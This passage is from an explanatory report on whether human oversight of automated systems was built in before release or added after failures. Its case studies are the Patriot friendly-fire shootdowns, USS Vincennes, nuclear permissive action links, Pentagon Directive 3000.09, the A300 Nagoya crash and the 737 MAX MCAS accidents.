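# Human oversight of automated systems: how often it was added only after a failure

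## What human oversight is and how the cases are sorted

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people watch, approve, correct or stop an automated system. The people who do this work include air defence crews, airline pilots, drivers of partly automated cars, content moderators and users of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands). Some laws now require oversight, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. The question here is how often the makers and operators of an automated system added the human check before they released it, and how often they did so only after something had gone wrong.

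In March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and called for more operator involvement and control.

### Four kinds of oversight

Researchers define human oversight differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the term to any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also require the activity to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation gives someone the job and trains them for it. Under this definition, a passer-by who switches off a misbehaving delivery robot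 does not count as oversight.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose using "control" for measures that act before or during operation, and "oversight" mainly for governance and for examination after the fact. They have a good reason, since preventing a failure is different from discovering one. But as they complain, laws and policy papers mostly use one word for both, so the broad sense is easier to apply to the documents. Four kinds of oversight in this broad sense matter for the cases.

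A confirmation step requires the system to wait for a person's approval before it acts, so if nobody answers, it does not act. In AI agents, this step is an approval prompt, a message asking the user to allow one action. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user must then do their own work and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time.

An override is a person's power to cancel or overrule what the system is doing. The system carries on unless somebody steps in, so the person must be able to use that power in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads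 and no clear guidelines on when to use it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Attention monitoring is equipment, such as a camera pointed at a driver's eyes, that checks whether the person supervising a system is watching. It matters because an override is useless to someone who is looking elsewhere. The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was looking away when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

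Human review is a person's examination of an automated decision, before or after it takes effect. It can overlap with a confirmation step, but it may also happen days later, perhaps only because somebody appealed. Late review suits decisions that people can undo. Banks, as Manheim and Homewood note, sometimes discover a fraud after the money has moved and can still reverse the transaction, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed. A required review may also not be done properly. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019 and sent out debt notices, staff were formally required to validate the notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

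Most of this oversight happens in real time or close to it, one decision at a time. Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower form, systemic oversight, in which developers follow a system's behaviour over many decisions, then retrain or redesign it.

Two human weaknesses can affect all of these arrangements. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a study in which radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI tool had suggested the wrong answer. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. The software developer Simon Willison describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through their session. Approval fatigue may partly explain this result.

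### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on weapons usually distinguish a confirmation step from an override by referring to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a confirmation step, a person "in the loop" approves each act, while with an override, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives a widely cited version of the distinction. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses the same three categories.

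The US military has official terms that nearly match. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but is designed so that operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly pairs semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised with "on the loop". The match is only rough because a "specific target group" can be a whole formation of tanks. Selecting the formation once satisfies the directive's definition, but a person strictly in the loop would approve every strike.

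The same article shows that whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop depends as much on orders as on what the machine can do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can fly a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, a choice of procedure that puts the operator in the loop.

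A confirmation step that rests on procedure can disappear when the procedure changes, even if the machine stays the same. This concern applies to the directive itself, which a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if a revision limited operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

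Both phrases can also make supervision sound stronger than it is. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Manheim and Homewood raise the same concern about people in the loop, some of whom are there only to meet a formal requirement in a process that wasn't designed to take their judgement into account.

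The terms also apply fairly well outside the military. A driver who watches the road while the car steers is on the loop, and a user who answers an agent's approval prompt is in the loop. A moderator who reviews appeals after a filter has deleted posts is neither in nor on the loop. Manheim and Homewood call this "human-after-the-loop".

### The sorting rule

The comparison covers 20 named systems, and each gets two entries. One gives the timing of the check, which has four possible values:

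- In place at release: the check existed when the system went into use.
- Added after a near miss: the check arrived after an event or discovery that showed a danger without causing the harm.
- Added after harm: the check arrived after an incident, meaning an event in which the system, in use, caused harm.
- Restored or strengthened after harm: a check had existed, but somebody had cut it, bypassed it or switched it off before the incident.

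The category for each case depends on when the check relevant to the failure was introduced. If a weapon fires at the wrong aircraft, the relevant check is the one between identifying a target and firing. Counting any check at all would put nearly every case under "in place at release", because nearly every machine has an off switch from its first day.

Release means the moment a system begins to act on people outside its maker's own tests, so a trial on public roads counts. When a maker adds a new automatic function to an older machine, the release date is that of the new function.

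Without the fourth value, "added after harm" would cover both systems that never had a check and systems whose check had been dismantled, even though the faults differ. The designers of a system with no check may never have seen the danger, whereas a dismantled check means somebody saw it early enough to install a safeguard, which was later removed for cost, speed or convenience.

The other entry records whether the repair was a human decision, a technical limit, or both. A technical limit is a safeguard that needs no human decision, such as a blocked command or a second sensor. Manheim and Homewood list programmed constraints, sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from everything outside them), and safety cages around industrial robots. Some processes, such as fuel injection in a car engine (also their example), run too fast for anyone to supervise, so a limit is the only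 choice.

This entry is needed because many repairs add no human. A company that responds to an accident with better software makes its product safer, perhaps much safer, but it does not add human oversight, so counting the change would inflate the total. The two kinds of repair also fail in different ways. A programmed limit doesn't get tired or distracted as people do, but it covers only the situations its designers specified, whereas people can judge a situation that nobody foresaw.

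Attention monitoring is hard to classify as either a human decision or a technical limit, because it is equipment meant to keep a person supervising. This report lists it under human decision. If the equipment also stops the car when the driver fails to respond, that part is a technical limit and the entry is "both".

To illustrate the rule, suppose a water company installs a reservoir gate that opens without human approval whenever a sensor reads a high water level. The sensor fails, the gate opens, and the water floods a campsite downstream and injures two people. The company then changes the software so that the gate stays shut until the duty engineer confirms. The timing is "added after harm", and the addition is a human decision, in the form of a confirmation step.

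If the campsite had been empty and the water had damaged nothing, the timing would be "added after a near miss". If an engineer had confirmed every opening for years until the company dropped the night shift to save money, and the company had brought the shift back after the flood, the check would be "restored or strengthened after harm". If the company had responded to the injuries by fitting a second sensor and letting the gate open only when both agreed, the timing would still be "added after harm", but the repair would be a technical limit, and the reservoir would have no more human oversight than before.

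### What counts as evidence of timing

Four sorts of document can date a check: an investigation report, a recall notice, a company statement and a law.

Investigation reports are usually the best source for what existed on the day of the failure, because investigators interview the people involved and examine the equipment. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, records that the Patriot crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, which readers might not guess from the words "largely automatic". Reports are weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. The Defense Science Board wrote that a protocol with more operator oversight "will be needed". This shows that the protocol still lacked enough oversight in 2005, but only a later document could show that more was added.

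A recall notice, in which a manufacturer tells owners and a regulator about a defect and its remedy, gives dates for both. Company statements are good evidence of when a feature appeared but weaker evidence of why, since a company may prefer to present a repair as a long-planned improvement. A law shows when a check became compulsory, but some operators will have had the check earlier and others may have ignored the law, so evidence about the system itself is also needed.

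The timing values record only the order of events, so these documents do not have to prove that the failure caused the change. A check added a month after an accident may have been in preparation for a year. A case is stronger when a document does give the cause. An accident report that never mentions an override does not show whether the system had one.

The comparison includes these 20 systems because investigators, regulators, courts or companies documented them well enough to show when the human check was introduced. They are not a random sample, and failures produce more records than successes, so the proportions among the 20 are not reliable estimates for automated systems in general.

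## Weapons: the decision to fire

Three of the 20 systems are weapons. Two, Patriot and Aegis, defend troops and ships against air attack, and both have shot down aircraft by mistake. The third is the US nuclear weapon, which received a coded lock in the 1960s although nobody had fired one without permission.

### How a Patriot engagement works

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual, this cabin is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and an engagement goes through four steps:

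1. Detection: the radar searches a volume of sky, and the computer follows each object it finds as a "track".
2. Classification: the computer compares the track's flight path with stored criteria for aircraft and missiles. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The track then gets a label such as friend, unknown or hostile.
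3. Recommendation: the computer ranks the targets by priority and displays them to the operators.
4. Launch: the computer sends guidance data to a launcher, which runs an automatic countdown and fires. The radar then guides the missile towards the target.

In semi-automatic mode, the operators choose the target and must confirm before the system fires. In automatic mode, the computer selects and engages targets while the operators watch, and they can only override it. UPI (2003) lists the override commands, which include one that blocks automatic launches against a particular target and another that destroys a missile in flight.

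In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore advised crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to work through every step themselves. In Hawley's view, the Army came out of the war with far too much faith in the automatic mode. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the consequences, but it had no effect.

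### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence, these criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

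This battery was in semi-automatic mode. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) states that it needed human approval for each engagement, which is consistent with the British finding that the crew launched the missile. The crew approved the wrong target, an example of automation bias. The British inquiry put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

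The inquiry's list of contributory factors includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic around them, and they had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes in use. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, also takes "autonomous" here to mean cut off from headquarters. Other writers use the word for automatic operation. SpaceNews, for example, summarised the Defense Science Board's findings by writing that Patriot had been given "too much autonomy".

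After the Tornado's loss, commanders had units put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2, a battalion command post received a report of an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

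The standby arrangement was a confirmation step of a sort, but it failed because the person in charge either did not know or had forgotten that approving "ready" also meant approving "fire".

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the plane itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. If that is right, a person did decide to fire. Hawley's version is more detailed, and he studied the incidents for the Army with access to the inquiry documents. Scharre also puts the battery in automatic mode, but he relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so his account is not fully independent. Automatic mode is more likely, though less certain than the Tornado battery's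 semi-automatic mode.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army's figure of 18% is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board instead compared the two errors with the millions of chances the radars had to mistake a friend for an enemy, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. Both comparisons are fair, and the second shows that Patriot very rarely fired at a friendly aircraft it could see.

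No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, according to Central Command, and Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting aircraft at all. A Pentagon official suggested that crews could have set the system to exclude aircraft. This technical limit probably wouldn't have saved either plane, because the system had classified both as missiles.

Earlier tests had already shown the danger. In a 1988 exercise, UPI reported, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly jets that strayed into missile zones while jamming blocked their IFF and radio signals. With IFF working, the rate fell to 6%. A 1993 test again produced high levels of simulated friendly fire. Another simulation, presented in 1995, found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut such errors by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Friendly pilots who strayed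 off course corrected themselves within 79 seconds, while hostile pilots stayed off course for at least 90. This was good evidence for having crews wait before firing on aircraft, though a crew that believes a missile is coming can't wait a minute.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. This strict confirmation step was impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. Hawley writes that it took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

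The Defense Science Board wanted a longer-term change in how crews used the system. Its full report is classified, but Hawley quotes an unclassified recommendation that Patriot move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and accepted that a largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack. It objected to using one when Iraq had fired only a few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

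The clearest response was a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes as a replacement for the improvised standby arrangement. When Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. The Army also planned a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, where a larger team with more information would take over the firing decision from the two people in the cabin. Instructors began to teach crews how to question the computer's classification.

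In 2006 the Army tested the new centre together with a large software update, PDB-6, meant to fix problems exposed in Iraq. Hawley's team, which helped evaluate the test, found that friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during it. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. According to Hawley, the request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out these human problems.

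This result is discouraging because it shows that the Army could change the equipment and the chain of command and still have operators who weren't ready to use them. It doesn't prove that the new confirmation steps were useless. Poor training weakened the test as well as the crews' performance, as Hawley's team had warned beforehand, and Hawley gives no error rate to compare with the 18% from the war. *Machine Failing* (2024) suggests one reason such problems persist: when developers hear from military operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design.

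Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later. He acknowledged real improvements, above all the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong, but reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's judgement deserves more weight because he observed the testing himself.

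### USS Vincennes: a person decided

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking and attacking many targets at once from a ship. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

He had reasons to fear an attack. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet approach and chosen not to engage it. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave its commanders more freedom to shoot first. The airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

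*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence accidents, reconstructs what happened next, largely from the Pentagon's investigation. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47 a.m., and the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostility, although the pilots were probably not listening on those channels. Somebody then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Aegis display showed that it was climbing, but a senior officer who could have checked did not. The decision to fire came at 10:51, four minutes after the first radar contact.

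The mistake about altitude may have come from a change in track numbers. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and assigned the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Captain Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received data on the Navy plane, which, unlike the airliner, was descending.

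A nearby frigate, USS Sides, did not have Aegis but had the same radar data through a link with the Vincennes. Its captain decided against firing because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane, and his specialists identified its civilian signal almost as the Vincennes launched. The available information was therefore good enough for a person to make the right decision, at least if they were not in a gun battle.

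Pentagon investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and named combat stress as a probable factor. The study argues that "human error" is too simple an explanation when a crew has four minutes to interpret a complicated display. Its point about the track numbers is fair, but the comparison with the Sides suggests that stress and expectation mattered too. The Navy later ran a seven-year research project and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

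### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases across Europe, some already loaded on allied aircraft that could take off within minutes. American soldiers were supposed to keep control of the weapons until the president authorised their use. That December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and saw how weak that control could be. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, later recalled a lone young American sentry with a rifle guarding nuclear-armed planes with foreign pilots.

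Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, who were working on a coded switch. The committee reported its concerns to President Kennedy in early 1961. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered such devices for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The devices, which became known as permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code. Higher authorities hold the code, so the people who have the weapon cannot use it on their own.

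The locks were added because the committee discovered how weak American control over the weapons was. They were mainly a protection against unauthorised use, for instance by an allied crew or a rogue officer, though no such use had occurred. They were not prompted by the accident of January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The tour of the bases came before the accident, which also involved a different danger.

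The locks belong in this comparison, although a nuclear bomb does not pick targets as Patriot can, because they are an unusually pure confirmation step. The people on the spot cannot skip it by changing a procedure or flipping a switch. The locks are easier to enforce than a check on air defence, both because they cannot be skipped this way and because a president may have minutes or hours to release a code, while a Patriot crew may have seconds to act.

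### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, or even to watch the weapon while it operates. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The weapon may then select individual targets itself.

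Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and operators need training and controls they can easily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, and Patriot and Aegis do exactly this in automatic mode. The exemption is reasonable given how fast missiles arrive, but it leaves the two kinds of weapon with the worst record of those described here outside the strictest procedure.

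The 2003 Patriot shootdowns probably influenced the directive, though it is hard to tell how much. Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, uses them as a main example in his later work on the risks of autonomous weapons. One of the directive's stated aims is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", and its requirement for clear controls addresses the kind of confusion that led to Lieutenant White's death. But the text does not mention Patriot, and by 2012 officials also had new generations of drones to think about.

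Hawley writes that automated air defences had already operated for about 20 years under a similar legal requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and in his experience it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

Some critics want the current phrase defined for the same reason. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the Army War College, urges the department to spell out what appropriate human judgement means throughout an engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. A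 number is easier to enforce than a phrase, but five seconds is much less than the full minute the Tornado crew may have had or the four minutes the captain of the Vincennes had.

The 90-day review that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September. Until the Pentagon issues a revised directive, the 2023 text remains in force. It is department policy, not law, so a later administration can weaken or drop it without a vote in Congress.

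### How the three systems sort

| System | Timing of the check | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Restored or strengthened after harm | Both |
| Aegis | In place at release | Human decision |
| US nuclear weapons | Added after a near miss (a discovery, not an accident) | Human decision |

Patriot is the hardest system to classify. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a confirmation step, which on its own would put Patriot under "in place at release". But the Army had fielded Patriot with an instruction not to use automatic mode, later dropped that restriction, and added Weapon Safe after the loss of the F/A-18 to restore explicit consent. The repair counts as both a software change and a change to the human role.

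With Aegis, a person made the decision to fire from the start, and got it wrong. The Navy's new displays count as leaving the decision to people because they help the crew judge and do not block a launch by themselves.

The nuclear locks came after deployment, so they can't count as in place at release. No accident or unauthorised use prompted them, but they count as a "near miss" because that value also covers discovering a danger before it causes harm, as the committee did on its 1960 tour of the bases. Although the locks are hardware, they count as a human decision because they open only when an authorised person provides the code.

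## Aircraft: the pilot's power to overrule automation

An autopilot adjusts an airliner's controls continuously, so a pilot can't approve each movement the way a Patriot crew can approve a launch. Pilots instead check the automation by overriding it. Three of the 20 systems come from aviation. Pilots struggled against two of them, the Airbus A300's autopilot and a Boeing 737 MAX function called MCAS, and lost control. The third, TCAS, warns crews of an impending collision. In 2002 it gave two crews sound advice, but one crew obeyed a human controller's instruction to do the opposite.

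### How a pilot takes control back

The A300 and 737 MAX accidents both involved pitch, the movement of the nose up or down. Two surfaces on the tail control it. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. The horizontal stabiliser is larger and tilts more slowly. It "trims" the aircraft so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling to hold it steady. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an accident summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the A300's stabiliser has about three times the area of its elevator. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the nose can rise even when a pilot pushes the column all the way forward.

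The simplest way to take over is to press the button that disconnects the autopilot. On many aircraft, pushing or pulling the control column hard enough also disconnects it. On the A300 this took 15 kilograms of force, and it did not work in every mode. Pilots also have separate controls for trim. On the 737, switches on each control wheel move the stabiliser electrically, and two cut-out switches between the seats disconnect its motor from both the pilots' switches and the automation. The crew must then turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

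None of these controls reverses what the automation has already done. If an autopilot has tilted the stabiliser to its limit, the stabiliser stays there after the pilot disconnects the autopilot until somebody trims it back.

### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines sped up and the aircraft drifted above its proper path. Thirteen seconds later one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would bring the aircraft back down. But the autopilots engaged in go-around mode, which commands a climb.

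The first officer kept pushing the column forward, on the captain's instructions. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese inquiry, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders. As the first officer pushed the elevator nose-down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser nose-up to compensate, and the stabiliser reached its limit in under 20 seconds. He apparently tried the electric trim switch three times, but it did not work while the autopilot was on. The audible warning of stabiliser movement was also inactive, and the trim wheels were outside the pilots' normal view in a dark cockpit.

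After 31 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. An automatic system meant to prevent stalls then increased the thrust, which raised the nose further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over and tried to go around, but the nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

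The crew could have overridden the autopilot by pressing the disconnect button at once, then trimmed the aircraft and continued by hand. Instead they pushed against the autopilot, a natural reaction that made things worse. In go-around mode, however hard they pushed, they moved only the elevator, and the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser. Airbus's manual described this partial override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, but also warned that using it could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The commission thought pilots could read the first passage as recommending the override and the second as prohibiting it.

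Airbus already knew about the danger from three earlier incidents, in all of which the crews recovered:

- In March 1985, an A300 crew pushed against an autopilot that was trying to hold its altitude, and the nose pitched up to 24 degrees.
- In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever, as at Nagoya. The nose rose past 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots.
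- In February 1991, an A310 at Moscow pitched up until it was almost vertical, then stalled and climbed repeatedly before the crew regained control.

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force, except in go-around mode and the last part of a landing. Flight 140's aircraft had this version. In June 1993, after incidents at Helsinki and Moscow, Airbus issued a service bulletin offering airlines a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the bulletin "recommended", not "mandatory".

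China Airlines judged the work not urgent and planned to modify its flight control computers whenever they needed repair. It had sent eight for repair in 1992, so the modifications could have started fairly soon, but it sent none between the bulletin and the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft from going out of trim. It blamed the delay partly on Airbus, which had not clearly explained the reasons for the change, and on the French authorities, who had not made it compulsory. This is fair, since the airline had little reason to treat the bulletin as a warning. According to the FAA, the bulletin's classification cited operational benefits or passenger comfort.

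Training hadn't fixed the problem either. After the Moscow incident, Airbus added a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around to its simulator course. The first officer's instructor ticked that item on the training checklist in 1992, but investigators couldn't establish what the exercise had involved. The captain trained elsewhere, with an older checklist that didn't include it.

After the crash, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the modification within a week. France made it compulsory in August, and the FAA did so in November with a 60-day deadline. The modification let pilots switch off the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing hard on the controls. It did not cover go-arounds below 400 feet, and the commission warned that a modified aircraft could still go out of trim there. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended a disconnection that would work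 at any altitude and in any mode.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In Boeing's tests, they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.

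The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. The FAA (2020) found that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. Several commands could therefore add up to more than the crew could counter with the elevator.

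Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In six minutes the automation pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew corrected it each time until the last few. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain used the cut-out switches, and they trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

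The override could therefore work, but that crew had to find it without knowing what was causing the problem. Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS or on how to disable it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

The FAA's first remedy relied on the pilots. On November 7, 2018, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included using the cut-out switches, while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

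The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cut-out switches, after the second MCAS command. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, someone seems to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The crew may have switched it back on because the hand wheel was too hard to turn. A crew that uses the cut-out switches before correcting the trim has only that wheel to correct it with. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, notes that the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position.

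### What certification assumed about pilots

Certification is aviation's form of testing before release. A manufacturer must show, by analysis and tests, that a new design meets the regulator's safety rules. Engineers rate the effect of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Boeing thus used the pilots' ability to override MCAS to justify less stringent requirements for the system. If pilots took longer to respond than Boeing assumed, the rating was too low.

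The assumed reaction time was four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot could easily manage. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumed reaction times. They came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second figure was decades old. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected.

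Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But the NTSB found that these tests left out the sensor failure that would set MCAS off. The pilots in the tests did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and a control column that vibrates to warn of a stall. The accident crews had to deal with all of these while the nose kept dropping.

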